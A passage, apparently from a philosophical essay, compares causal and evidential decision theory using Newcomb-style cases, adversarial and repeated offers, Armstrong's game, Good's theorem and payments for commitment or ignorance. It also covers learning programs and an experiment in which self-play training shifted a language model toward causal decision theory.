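Before the game, Demon predicts almost perfectly what Chooser would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. If he expects the same announcement either way, he learns nothing from it and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if her announcement surprises him.

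After heads, Chooser says "Up" under any theory, because "Down" pays nothing, and Demon knows this. After tails, her expected payoffs depend on what he predicted she would say. If he predicted "Up", he guesses at random, so "Up" pays an average of (40 + 28)/2 = 34 and "Down" an average of (0 + 44)/2 = 22. If he predicted "Down", he takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so "Up" pays 40 and "Down" pays 44. These four payoffs are the ones in Weatherson's example of a choice on which versions of CDT disagree.

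On those numbers EDT chooses "Down" and Gallow's causal theory chooses "Up". The announcement of a follower of EDT therefore always reveals how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory says "Up" after tails as well as after heads. Demon can only guess, so her average is

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

An evidentialist could group people as Ahmed does. Among players who have seen tails, the follower of EDT does better, with 44 against 34. She does worse only after heads. Both players then say "Up", but she gets 40 while the other gets an average of 220, because Demon knows that the other would have said "Up" anyway. This reply defends EDT's choice after tails, but an evidentialist who gives it must refuse to judge the theory by its overall returns, which Ahmed and Price appealed to in Newcomb's problem.

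The size of the top prize also determines which theory has the higher average return. If we replace 400 with x, the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x)/4, which is more than 42 only when x is more than 60. Yet no one can win x after tails, which is the only point where the two theories disagree. So when we compare average returns, we are asking which theory would have been best to adopt at the start. Under both theories, the evaluation of a choice doesn't depend on the answer to that question.

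### Losing money and missing a gain

Oesterheld and Conitzer object to CDT because the buyer gives up money he could have kept, not because he earns less than he would have under another theory.

EDT's follower loses nothing in Weatherson's game, because every payoff is zero or more. She just gets 85 less on average than she would with Gallow's theory. If someone charged 100 to play, she would expect to win 42 on average and would decline, while a follower of Gallow's theory would pay and expect to finish 27 ahead. A two-boxer would likewise decline to play an overpriced Newcomb's problem. So Weatherson's lesson doesn't carry over directly to voluntary losses. The buyer's loss also comes from the payoffs of the choice he is making, not from missing a prize he could have won only if the coin had landed the other way.

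(Wells argues that followers of EDT end up poorer in a sequence of choices even when everyone has the same opportunities, which Ahmed disputes in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*.)

The opportunity defence is also much weaker for a voluntary loss. Most two-boxers never had access to the million that the one-boxer took home, but every buyer could have kept his dollar, whatever was in the boxes. We can check this by grouping people as Schwarz recommends. Suppose 800 causalists each receive the adversarial offer once, and half buy box 1 and half buy box 2. The seller correctly predicts that they will all buy, but she sometimes predicts the wrong box. She predicts box 1 for 400 of them, of whom 300 buy it and 100 buy box 2. All 400 have the same boxes, with nothing in box 1 and $3 in box 2. The 300 lose $1 each and the 100 gain $2 each, so the group loses $100, or $0.25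 per person. Anyone who declined those boxes would have lost nothing.

So even when the opportunities are equal, the buyers do worse than people who decline. A causalist can object that this group combines two acts, buying box 1 and buying box 2, and that buying box 2 would have been better than declining for all 400. But none of them knew that box 2 was the full one. If they had chosen independently of the seller's prediction, half of them would have picked box 2, and they would have gained $0.50 each on average. CDT assigns the buyer's better box an expected gain of at least that much, but he could count on it only if he were unpredictable.

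Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a dialogue in which Chloe, a causalist, runs into this difficulty while comparing herself with her evidentialist friend Erica. Chloe tries to make the comparison fair by evaluating her choices as though nobody could predict them, but gives this up when Erica objects that Chloe knows she is predictable. She settles on comparing what each person wasted, which is how much more the alternative would have brought, on average, to someone who chose as that person did.

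They apply the standard to a game with two envelopes, X and Y. Y always contains $20. X contains $100 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Someone who takes X gets $10 on average and could have had $20, so she wastes an average of $10. Someone who takes Y gets $20 but would have got an average of $90 from X, so she wastes an average of $70. Chloe takes X. She knows this will leave her poorer than Erica, and says that being rational can make a person poorer.

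Nobody loses money in the envelope game, but a small change produces a voluntary loss. If we subtract $20 from every payoff, taking Y amounts to declining, and taking X amounts to paying $20 for an envelope that is probably empty. The amounts wasted are the same as before, so Chloe pays and expects to be $10 poorer. For theories on which only differences between payoffs matter, missing a gain and losing money can be the same choice measured from different starting points. It matters more whether the agent has a safe option. In Newcomb's problem, the only guaranteed payoff the agent could have instead of gambling on the prediction is the $1,000 that a two-boxer takes anyway.

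Chloe's standard might even protect her from the original adversarial offer. Gallow treats choices with more than two options slightly differently, but suppose we measure waste against the best alternative and the seller's errors are evenly split. The best alternative is then worth $1.625 whether she buys a box or declines. She wastes $1.625 by declining and $1.875 by buying, so she declines. But a seller with only one box, filled by the same rule, could still exploit her. She would buy it, because buying would waste $0.25 and declining would waste $1.25.

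A causalist can also accuse followers of EDT of losing money voluntarily. Greene quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by Joyce in which a psychologist offers the agent $1,000 on Monday, having deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account on Friday if he predicted that she would refuse. Suppose instead that a collector asks her for $1,000, and that the psychologist, who has no connection with the collector, made the deposit if he predicted that she would pay. If he is right 90% of the time, the conditional expectations are

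V(pay) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = $899,000

V(refuse) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000

and a follower of EDT pays. The collector makes $1,000 on either theory's accounting, and she would have been $1,000 richer if she had refused, whatever was in her account. To a causalist, this looks like a voluntary loss in every state.

So a stranger's profit isn't enough to show that the person who paid was irrational, since an evidentialist will also count the deposit. She expects to have far more money on Monday evening than she had before the psychologist made his prediction, and any observer would agree. The causalist replies that the payment did not cause the deposit. The buyer in the adversarial offer gets only the box for his dollar and has no deposit to set against his loss.

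## Repeated offers and long-run loss

A buyer who accepts the adversarial offer once has a one in four chance of finding $3 in his box and ending up $2 richer. The seller's profit is much more reliable if she repeats the offer many times.

Suppose the seller makes 100 predictions and seals 100 pairs of boxes before the first day. She offers the buyer one pair a day on the usual terms, and he buys a box every time. Each prediction has a 0.75 probability of being right, independently of the others. Because she sealed all the boxes in advance, nothing he does on one day can change what is in the boxes on another.

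Each purchase loses $1 with probability 0.75 and gains $2 with probability 0.25. The mean is −$0.25, and the variance is

0.75 × (−1)² + 0.25 × 2² − (−0.25)² = 1.6875

The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the mean, is the square root of this, about $1.30. Over n purchases the mean loss grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. After 100 purchases the mean loss is $25 and the standard deviation is about $13. The buyer finishes ahead only if at least 34 of his boxes are full, because 33 full boxes bring him $99 and he has paid $100.

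| Offers | Mean total | Standard deviation | Chance that the buyer finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.25 | $1.30 | 25% |
| 10 | −$2.50 | $4.11 | 22% |
| 100 | −$25 | $12.99 | 3% |
| 1,000 | −$250 | $41.08 | about 2 in a billion |

A less accurate seller needs more purchases to make it very likely that the buyer loses money overall. If she is right 51% of the time and the prize is $2.02, the buyer still has a 46% chance of being ahead after 100 purchases, and it would take roughly 35,000 purchases to reduce that chance to 3%.

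The figures also depend on her errors being independent. Suppose she is always right about three quarters of people and always wrong about the rest, and the buyer doesn't know which group he is in. After 100 purchases he has either lost $100 or gained $200. His mean result is still −$25, but his chance of finishing ahead is 25%, the same as for one purchase.

### Why the loss is still not sure

The buyer is not certain to lose over 100 days, because most of the possible sequences of predictions would leave him richer. On any given day, two of the seller's three possible predictions put $3 in the box he buys. If she had predicted the other box every day, he would be $200 richer, whichever boxes he chose. The sequences that leave him richer are improbable given his purchases, but he can't rule them out and did nothing to prevent them.

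If the offers went on forever, the buyer's average result would converge to −$0.25 with probability 1, given that he keeps buying. The loss would be certain given that he keeps buying, as it is with an infallible seller, but it would still not be a sure loss.

### Two frequencies in one record

A critic may hope that the long run makes the dispute about expectations irrelevant. Nobody needs a theory of expectation to count the buyer's money after 1,000 days, and causalists and evidentialists will both forecast that he'll be about $250 poorer. They disagree again when they turn the record into advice. Suppose he bought each box 500 times, the seller never expected him to decline, and her errors were evenly spread:

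| | Box 1 full | Box 1 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Days he bought box 1 | 125 | 375 |
| Days he bought box 2 | 375 | 125 |
| All days | 500 | 500 |

Box 1 was full on 25% of the days he bought it and on 50% of all days. Using the 25% frequency, the conditional expectation of buying box 1 is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. A causalist will instead use the 50% frequency, which gives a causal expectation of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50.

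He can also apply the law of large numbers to his own credences. Suppose that before the first day he thinks each of 100 predictions is equally likely to name either box, independently of the rest. By those credences, any fixed schedule of 100 purchases would earn him $50 on average and leave him ahead with a probability above 99.9%. Conditional on his following that schedule, the probability that he ends up ahead is only 3%.

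The causalist can also look back over the 1,000 sealed pairs and say that buying the other box each day would have made him $1,250 in total. But he could not have followed the rule "buy the box you are not going to buy". He could have declined every day and been $250 better off, and after 1,000 days he can hardly blame that difference on bad luck.

### What the buyer can learn

The buyer may not know at first how accurate the seller is. He will find out, but he will keep buying, because at any level of accuracy some box has a causal expectation of at least $0.50. He may also notice which predictions she tends to make, and stronger evidence that one box is empty makes the other more attractive to him. For example, if he becomes 80% confident that she predicted box 1, then box 2 has a causal expectation of at least 0.8 × $3 − $1 = $1.40.

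He might also treat his own inclinations as evidence. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two slot machines. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether he is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, and the casino sets that machine to pay out less often. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. Inspectors who assign players to machines at random find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. A gambler who always went against his inclination would win 45% of the time.

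Standard learning programs did no better than random choice here, because they compared the two machines' overall payout rates, which are equal. Bareinboim and colleagues then gave a program access to its own inclination and had it compare following that inclination with going against it. In simulations of 1,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the standard program fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play, and their program fell about one win short.

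The same trick would work on a seller who predicted only the buyer's first inclination. But the seller in the adversarial offer predicts what he finally buys, so she has already accounted for any change of mind.

### Armstrong's game

Stuart Armstrong devised a game in which an agent who follows CDT seems to go on losing forever. In each round the player says "zero", "one" or "leave". If he leaves, the game is over. If he names a number and a predictor called Omega foresaw it, he loses 1 unit and plays another round. If Omega was wrong, he gains 3 units and the game ends. At least one number has an even chance or better of differing from the prediction, so naming it has a causal expectation of at least

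0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

and the player never leaves. Against a perfect Omega he loses a unit every round. Against an Omega who is right 90% of the time, he loses 9 units on average before he wins 3.

Armstrong concluded that such a player can never learn that Omega is good at predicting him, although he can learn that it is good at predicting other people. That seems too strong, because the player can keep a record of Omega's successes against him and forecast that he'll lose the next round as well. But under CDT he can't count that forecast as a reason against naming a number. *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem* reports that Cavalcanti made a similar argument about physics in a 2010 paper, *Causation, Decision Theory, and Bell's Theorem*. If an agent gives any credence to certain causal explanations of quantum phenomena, CDT requires her to bet against quantum mechanics in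 some feasible games, whatever evidence she acquires.

Some readers replied to Armstrong that learning isn't a decision theory's job. A decision theory recommends an act given a model of the world, so it isn't at fault if the player's model is wrong. But the player still plays even if his model is accurate in every detail, including Omega's success rate.

Others thought he would notice that leaning towards either number makes the other look better, see that this will never end, and walk away. He may well do so, but CDT gives him no reason to, because when he is evenly divided between the numbers, each still has a causal expectation of 1 and leaving is worth 0.

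A more promising reply is that a long losing streak should persuade him that his choice somehow influences the prediction. Let c be his credence in such an influence. If it exists, he loses 1 by playing, and otherwise he expects to gain 1 when he is evenly divided, so playing is worth

−c + (1 − c) = 1 − 2c

and he leaves once c is above one half. The losing streak may not get him there, however, because a good forecaster who has no such link to his choice would produce exactly the same streak. Suppose he starts with a credence of 90% that Omega is guessing, 9% that it is a perfect forecaster and 1% that his choice controls the prediction. The streak eliminates guessing but leaves the other two in the ratio 9 to 1, so c never rises above 10%. He needs a different kind of evidence, such as a friend who reads the prediction before he chooses.

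He could instead revise what he counts as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* describes another repeated problem that traps agents who think of causes as physical processes ordered in time. It proposes defining causation by what constrains the sources of variation in a system, and a version of CDT that uses this definition avoids the trap. Many causalists would be reluctant to accept the definition, since they defend two-boxing on the ground that the prediction came first.

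Armstrong's calculation also considers one round at a time. Suppose Omega is right 90% of the time, so that a player who never leaves loses 6 units on average over the whole game. If the player expects to go on like that and is evenly divided about the current prediction, naming a number is worth

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 6) = −2

and he leaves at once. If he expects to leave after one more loss, naming a number is worth 1 and he stays. A far-sighted follower of CDT therefore stops if he thinks he would otherwise carry on, and carries on if he thinks he is about to stop.

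### When today's refusal affects tomorrow's boxes

The seller may not seal all the boxes in advance. If she makes a new prediction each morning based on the buyer's earlier choices, what he chooses now affects her later predictions, and CDT requires him to take this into account.

Suppose the buyer is evenly divided between the boxes today, so that refusing costs him $0.50 by his causal expectation. If the seller expects him to refuse tomorrow, she will fill both boxes, and he can buy either for a gain of $2. On an ordinary day he forecasts a loss of $0.25, so he would be $2.25 better off tomorrow if she filled both. Refusing today is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that she does so by more than about 22 percentage points (0.50 / 2.25).

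In a repeated Newcomb's problem, taking one box today costs $1,000, but a follower of CDT will do it if it raises the chance of finding the $1 million tomorrow by more than 0.1 percentage points. She will therefore usually take one box until the last day and then take both.

Neither she nor the buyer has accepted the evidentialist's reason for refusing. The buyer refuses so that he can buy on better terms later, and on the last day he has no reason to refuse. A seller who wants to keep exploiting him can seal the boxes beforehand or recruit other sellers who each make him a single offer and don't share information.

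### Rock-paper-scissors against a program

The online program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, which had won 61% more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it had lost, makes the repeated offer less exotic. Suppose it pays a player $6 whenever she wins and takes $5 whenever she loses, with nothing changing hands after a draw. Her causal expectations depend on her credences about its next throw:

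U(rock) = 6 × P(scissors) − 5 × P(paper)

U(paper) = 6 × P(rock) − 5 × P(scissors)

U(scissors) = 6 × P(paper) − 5 × P(rock)

The three values add up to $1, whatever her credences are, so at least one throw is always worth a third of a dollar or more. Under CDT she should therefore play, at least if she considers each round separately. But a typical player loses 161 rounds for every 100 she wins. Over those 261 rounds she collects $600 and pays $805, an average loss of about $0.79 for each round that isn't a draw.

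After an hour of this, most people would stop playing for money. They would only need to think that the program keeps guessing their throws, not that their throws cause the program's. A causalist could let a die choose her throws, which would earn her about $0.33 a round. She might also set up a pattern and then break it, since the program learns from her past throws. But if she has no die and the program predicts when she will break her patterns, the causal expected value of playing another round is still higher than that of stopping.

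### Programs that learn from their rewards

A simple learning program would probably learn not to buy from the adversarial seller. If it tries each option many times and records the average reward, it gets about −$0.25 for each box and $0 for declining, so it declines. It doesn't need a causal model, because the averages it records estimate conditional expectations. In the experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learners likewise settled on the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

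Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified adversarial offer. A program repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 if the program takes the safe option and 0 otherwise. They require a rational learner to keep testing rival hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward, and to reject a hypothesis indefinitely only if the rewards fall short of what it promised. One way to build such a learner is an auction in which the hypotheses bid for control, and the highest bidder pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward.

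The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is always correct, so the learner can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the learner must expect at least 0.5 each round. Its expectations can't exceed its actual rewards on average, so its long-run average reward must be at least 0.5. The risky option yields nothing whenever the learner takes it, so the learner ends up taking the safe option in almost every round.

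Many studies of learning use a different standard, called regret, which compares a program's total with what the best single option would have earned over the same rounds. The goal is for regret per round to shrink to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no program can achieve this here without randomising. A program that always takes the safe option earns 0.5 a round, but the risky option would have earned 1, so its regret is 0.5 a round. It can halve its regret by taking each option half the time, but it then earns only 0.25 a round. Regret therefore ranks the program that earns the most below one that earns half as much, because it counts what an untaken option would have earned with the prediction held fixed, which is the comparison a causalist makes.

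Some programs that learn only from their own rewards act like causalists. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the value of each act in an environment that responds to their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing yields 10 or 0, depending on the prediction, and two-boxing yields 5 more in either case. A program that always took one box would earn 10 a round, and one that always took both would earn 5. But when a one-boxing program occasionally tries two-boxing, its policy hardly changes, so the predictor still predicts one-boxing and the program earns 15. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which here means always taking both boxes.

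This case differs from the simple learner's in what the predictor forecasts. If it predicts each actual choice with a fixed accuracy, the opaque box is usually empty when the program experiments with taking both boxes, so the program learns to take one.

A program may also never settle on a policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the program's probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Always making the same throw guarantees a draw, but another throw would then win, so that policy isn't ratifiable. Mixing the three throws evenly is ratifiable and averages −3 a round. In simulations, the programs kept drifting from one throw to another, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never converge.

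An agent can avoid this by evaluating whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It takes one box when $10 and $1 are at stake and the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. However, it knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn about the problem.

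Training can also change which decision theory a language model's answers support. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters drew 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight of the answers cooperate, the cooperators average −0.07 and the defectors 1.07, so training favours defection even though a model that always cooperated would earn more than one that always defected.

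After 70 training steps on 32 prompts, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The scoring rule compared each answer with alternatives against the same set of opponents, so training never rewarded the model for its copies' tendency to do what it does.

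## Paying to bind oneself and paying not to learn

Repeating the adversarial offer makes the buyer's loss very likely but never sure. Critics of CDT have a stronger argument when an agent faces several choices in a row and can foresee her later choices. She may pay to bind herself to an act in advance, or pay to stay ignorant of something that would change her mind.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

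Suppose that on Monday a lawyer offers the agent a contract that will force her to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor will study her and fill the boxes on Tuesday, and she will choose on Wednesday. The predictor will take any contract into account, and is right 90% of the time whether or not she has signed one.

Signing on Monday influences the forecast, so CDT counts that influence in the contract's favour. If she signs, she has a 0.9 chance of finding the million and expects $900,000. If she doesn't, CDT will tell her on Wednesday to take both boxes, and she expects $101,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 for the contract. When the predictor's accuracy is q, the most she will pay, in dollars, is

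1,000,000 × q − [1,000,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000] = 1,000,000 × (2q − 1) − 1,000

Binding herself to one-box is worth $999,000 to her if the predictor is perfect, and this value falls to zero at an accuracy of 0.5005. EDT starts to favour one-boxing at the same accuracy, because the causal and conditional expectations are equal while she can still affect the forecast.

By Wednesday she would pay up to $1,000 to cancel the contract. But the lawyer can't count on selling her both the contract and the cancellation, because a predictor who expected her to cancel would predict two-boxing, and the contract would then be worthless on Monday. If no one expects the cancellation, she probably leaves with $1,001,000 minus the two fees.

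Suppose the contract costs $10,000. The columns below show what the predictor would forecast, which may depend on whether she signs.

| | One-boxing only if she signs | One-boxing either way | Two-boxing either way | One-boxing only if she doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Don't sign, take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
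| Don't sign, take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

She can't affect which column she is in. The payment is not a sure loss, and in the first column, the most likely one for a causalist, paying does far better than either free plan. Causalists who sign end up with $890,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for those who don't sign.

A critic can point to the bottom row, where someone takes one box without a contract, as a follower of EDT would. The predictor usually foresees this, so she is usually in the second column, and she expects $900,000 without paying a fee. The causalist can't do the same just by resolving on Monday to take one box. She pays $10,000 for the contract because she foresees that she will change her mind and take both boxes on Wednesday.

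Causalists reply that neither her aims nor her way of reasoning has changed. On Monday she could influence what went into the opaque box, and by Wednesday she has lost that influence. Similarly, a student isn't inconsistent if he will pay for lessons before an exam but not after it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the agent can still do on Wednesday what she paid on Monday to make herself do. But it explains why following the same theory leads to different choices on the two days.

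The change of mind can also have causes other than a loss of influence. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that CDT can recommend against its own later use even when the agent's first act provides evidence about the world without influencing it. In some of these cases, CDT also advises her to refuse free information.

### Good's theorem

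It seems obvious that free information can't make a decision worse, and the statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Skyrms says in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Suppose a gambler may bet $1 at even odds on a horse that she thinks has a 0.5 chance of winning. Betting and declining are each worth $0 to her on average. A tipster will forecast a win or a loss, each with probability 0.5. She thinks the horse has a 0.8 chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 0.2 chance if the tipster forecasts a loss. If she listens, she will bet only when the tipster forecasts a win, and that bet is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60. She hears that forecast half the time, so listening is worth $0.30.

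In general, let e stand for each thing she might learn, and let U(A | e) be the expected value of act A by the credences she would have after learning e. Good's theorem says that

max over A of Σ P(e) × U(A | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over A of U(A | e)

The left side is the average value, over everything she might learn, of the single act she picks. The right side is the average value when she picks the best act for each thing she might learn. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. It can do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on the whole country, because it could choose the same regime for every state.

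The proof assumes that finding out does not change the thing she is finding out about. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. The proof also assumes she is certain that she will update her credences by standard conditioning and then choose the best act. Pruss (2026) worries about experiments that nobody performs, which have no result if the world is indeterministic. One repair he considers assumes that performing an experiment without learning its result makes no difference to the expected value of any wager.

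Skyrms argued that Good's theorem fails for EDT but holds for CDT, provided the information is free and only tells the agent which state she is in. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls that argument "hand-wavy" and gives cases in which a causalist should prefer not to know. Maher's result also limits the theorem, because the decision to look may be evidence about the states.

### A causalist who pays not to look

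*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) presents a simpler form of Maher's example, a psychology experiment run by a Professor Finkelstein. A black box and a white box each contain a quarter. The agent may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. She gets both coins if she wins and pays $1 if she loses. Before deciding, she may look in the white box. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and if he predicted that she would, he left the quarter in the black box heads up.

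Suppose he otherwise left it tails up, his predictions are right 80% of the time, and the coin in the white box is no evidence about the other one. (At 60%, the figure Dziurosz-Serafinowicz uses, she would decline the bet even after looking.) She starts out equally likely to look or not, so her credence in heads is 0.5.

If she looks, her credence in heads will rise to 0.8. The bet will then be worth

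0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 1 = $0.20

and she will take it. If she doesn't look, her credence will fall to 0.2 and she will decline. But looking can't turn the coin over, so before she decides, CDT tells her to evaluate the bet she would make using her present credence:

0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25

Not looking is worth $0. If Finkelstein will open the white box and show her what is inside unless she pays him, she will pay up to $0.25 to keep it closed.

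Suppose he charges $0.20. She pays, declines the bet, and loses $0.20 whichever way up the coin is. She could have avoided this sure loss by looking and then declining the bet. People who look and bet make $0.20 on average, so she is also $0.40 worse off than they are on average. A follower of EDT looks and takes the bet.

A causalist can call the fee insurance against a bet that she now expects to lose money on. Once she has paid, she will be even more pleased with the insurance, because her credence in heads will be 0.2 and the bet will look worse. But if she had looked, she would have been pleased about that too, so both options are ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves, under certain assumptions, that looking is always ratifiable in cases of this kind, so a version of CDT that rules out only unratifiable acts never forbids looking. That version doesn't forbid paying Finkelstein either.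 Best-equilibrium versions of CDT do forbid paying him, because looking yields $0.20 given that she looks, while paying yields −$0.20 given that she pays.

Refusing to look can also make a causalist richer. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent will take either a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected him to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 by his present credences. If he looks, he will infer that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 by his present credences. So he will pay up to $0.50 not to look, although he doesn't care about the weather. But an agent who follows EDT would also refuse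 to look, and would pay more to avoid it, because people who don't look nearly always get $2 and people who do nearly always get $1.

In another of Schwarz's cases, looking isn't a symptom of anything. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if nothing favoured either, and has put $1 in it. A friend gives the agent a note that is 90% likely to name the box with the dollar. If she doesn't read the note, she will choose the box with the dollar anyway. If she reads it, she will follow it and expect $0.90, so she will pay up to $0.10 not to read it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's proof assumes that the final choice is not evidence about what is in the boxes, but in this case it is.

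### What followers of EDT pay for

If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both, because her choice gives no further evidence about contents she can already see. So on the Monday before the prediction, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 for the lawyer's contract, just as a causalist would. A critic who counts paying for such a contract against CDT must also count it against EDT.

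A follower of EDT will also pay after the prediction. In Skyrms's example, the experimenter offers to let her look into the opaque box, and warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, which is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. Her conditional expectation is $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't. If the experimenter charges for keeping the box closed, she will again pay up to $799,000, even though the contents of the box are already fixed. A causalist won't pay to keep the box closed, and may or may not look when looking is free.

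A follower of evidential decision theory will also pay not to learn in Arntzenius's baseball example. If the perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win, she will bet on the Red Sox, which costs her $0.70 on average. If she hears nothing, she will bet on the Yankees and make $0.70 on average, so she will pay up to $1.40 for silence. At a fee of $1.20, she is $0.20 poorer if the Yankees win and $3.20 poorer if they lose. On Arntzenius's analysis, a follower of CDT doesn't pay, because she bets on the Yankees even after hearing the prediction.

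Ahmed replies that we should compare only people who have the same information. This defends betting on the Red Sox once she has heard the prediction, but she still makes the payment. Before she hears the prediction, she has the same information as everyone else who hasn't heard it, and among those people, the ones who bet on the Yankees do better.

Wells devised a case in which a follower of EDT pays and a follower of CDT does not. As Weatherson describes it, the game has two steps. At the second step, a follower of EDT will make a choice that is bad, as judged from the first step, according to every plausible theory, including EDT. At the first step she can pay to prevent herself from making that choice, and she does. A follower of CDT has no need to pay, so he ends up richer.

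Ahmed replies that the comparison is unfair because each player knows at the first step which theory he or she will follow at the second, so the two have different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the causalist thinks the opaque box is empty and the evidentialist thinks it is full. If that difference makes comparisons of wealth unfair, evidentialists can't use them against two-boxers either. Weatherson also points out that a causalist who expected to start following EDT before the second step would pay to bind himself too. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an evidentialist who expected to follow CDT the next day would pay a fee to skip the adversarial offer. In both cases, the agent pays because of the theory she expects to follow later.

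### Free plans that beat the payment

Anyone who pays not to learn something could have learned it for free and then done what she was going to do anyway. If learning it doesn't change the payoffs, that plan saves her the fee in every state. No free plan does better in every state than paying for the lawyer's contract, because signing the contract can change what the predictor puts in the box.

| Payment | Who makes it | Free plan that is better in every state | Would she have followed it? |
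|---|---|---|---|
| To be bound to one box before the prediction | Causalist | None | – |
| Not to look in Finkelstein's white box | Causalist | Look, then decline the bet | No |
| Not to look out of the window | Both | Look, then take the white box | No |
| Not to read the friend's note | Causalist | Read it, then take the same box as without it | No |
| Not to look in the opaque box | Evidentialist | Look, then take both boxes | Yes |
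| Not to hear the baseball prediction | Evidentialist | Hear it, then bet on the Yankees | No |

Wells's case belongs with the payments for ignorance if binding the player only fixes her second choice, because she could have made the same choice without paying the fee. The contract, by contrast, shows only that the causalist's preference between one box and two will change once she can no longer influence the forecast.

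The causalist pays to avoid information only because she cannot settle her later choices in advance. Maher proves that CDT never recommends against free observation if the agent can control what she will do afterwards. With that control, the agent in Finkelstein's experiment could compare complete plans. Looking and declining the bet is worth $0, which is better than paying $0.20 not to look and then declining it.

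But control doesn't always make her richer. Schwarz describes a choice between two doors. The left door leads to a transparent box with $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever of these he thinks she would take. If she has no idea which one that is, then by her present credences, going right and taking the black box is worth only $5 as a plan, and the same is true for the white box. The best complete plan is therefore to go left for $7. But if she decides one step at a time, she goes right, because she expects to take the box with the $10.

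Without such control, the free plans in the table may not have been available to her. Ahmed and Salow discuss a risk-averse agent who pays a bookie $1 to withhold information, and then takes a gamble she could have had for free. Some philosophers reply that she wasted no money, because she knew she would not have chosen that gamble after hearing the information. The agent who pays Finkelstein can likewise say she knew she would not have declined the bet after looking. On this defence, she treats her later choice as a fact to plan around, although she is the one who will make it.

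Such payments can arise without a predictor, and even when EDT and CDT agree. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours, but the agent can't tell which three remain. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, and vice versa. She can buy a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, and another that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking she would buy neither, but after looking she would always buy the losing one. If perception works like this, which is disputed, then under both theories she would pay $0.20 not to look, even though she could look and buy nothing.

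A follower of EDT who pays to keep the opaque box closed can't defend herself by appealing to unavailable plans. Suppose the fee is $10,000. If she pays it and takes one box, she ends up with $990,000 or loses $10,000. If she had looked, she would have taken both boxes and been $11,000 better off, whether or not the opaque box was empty. To defend the payment, she has to say that looking would have been strong evidence that the box was empty, and causalists deny that such evidence is a reason for choosing.

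## Paying to avoid one's own later choice

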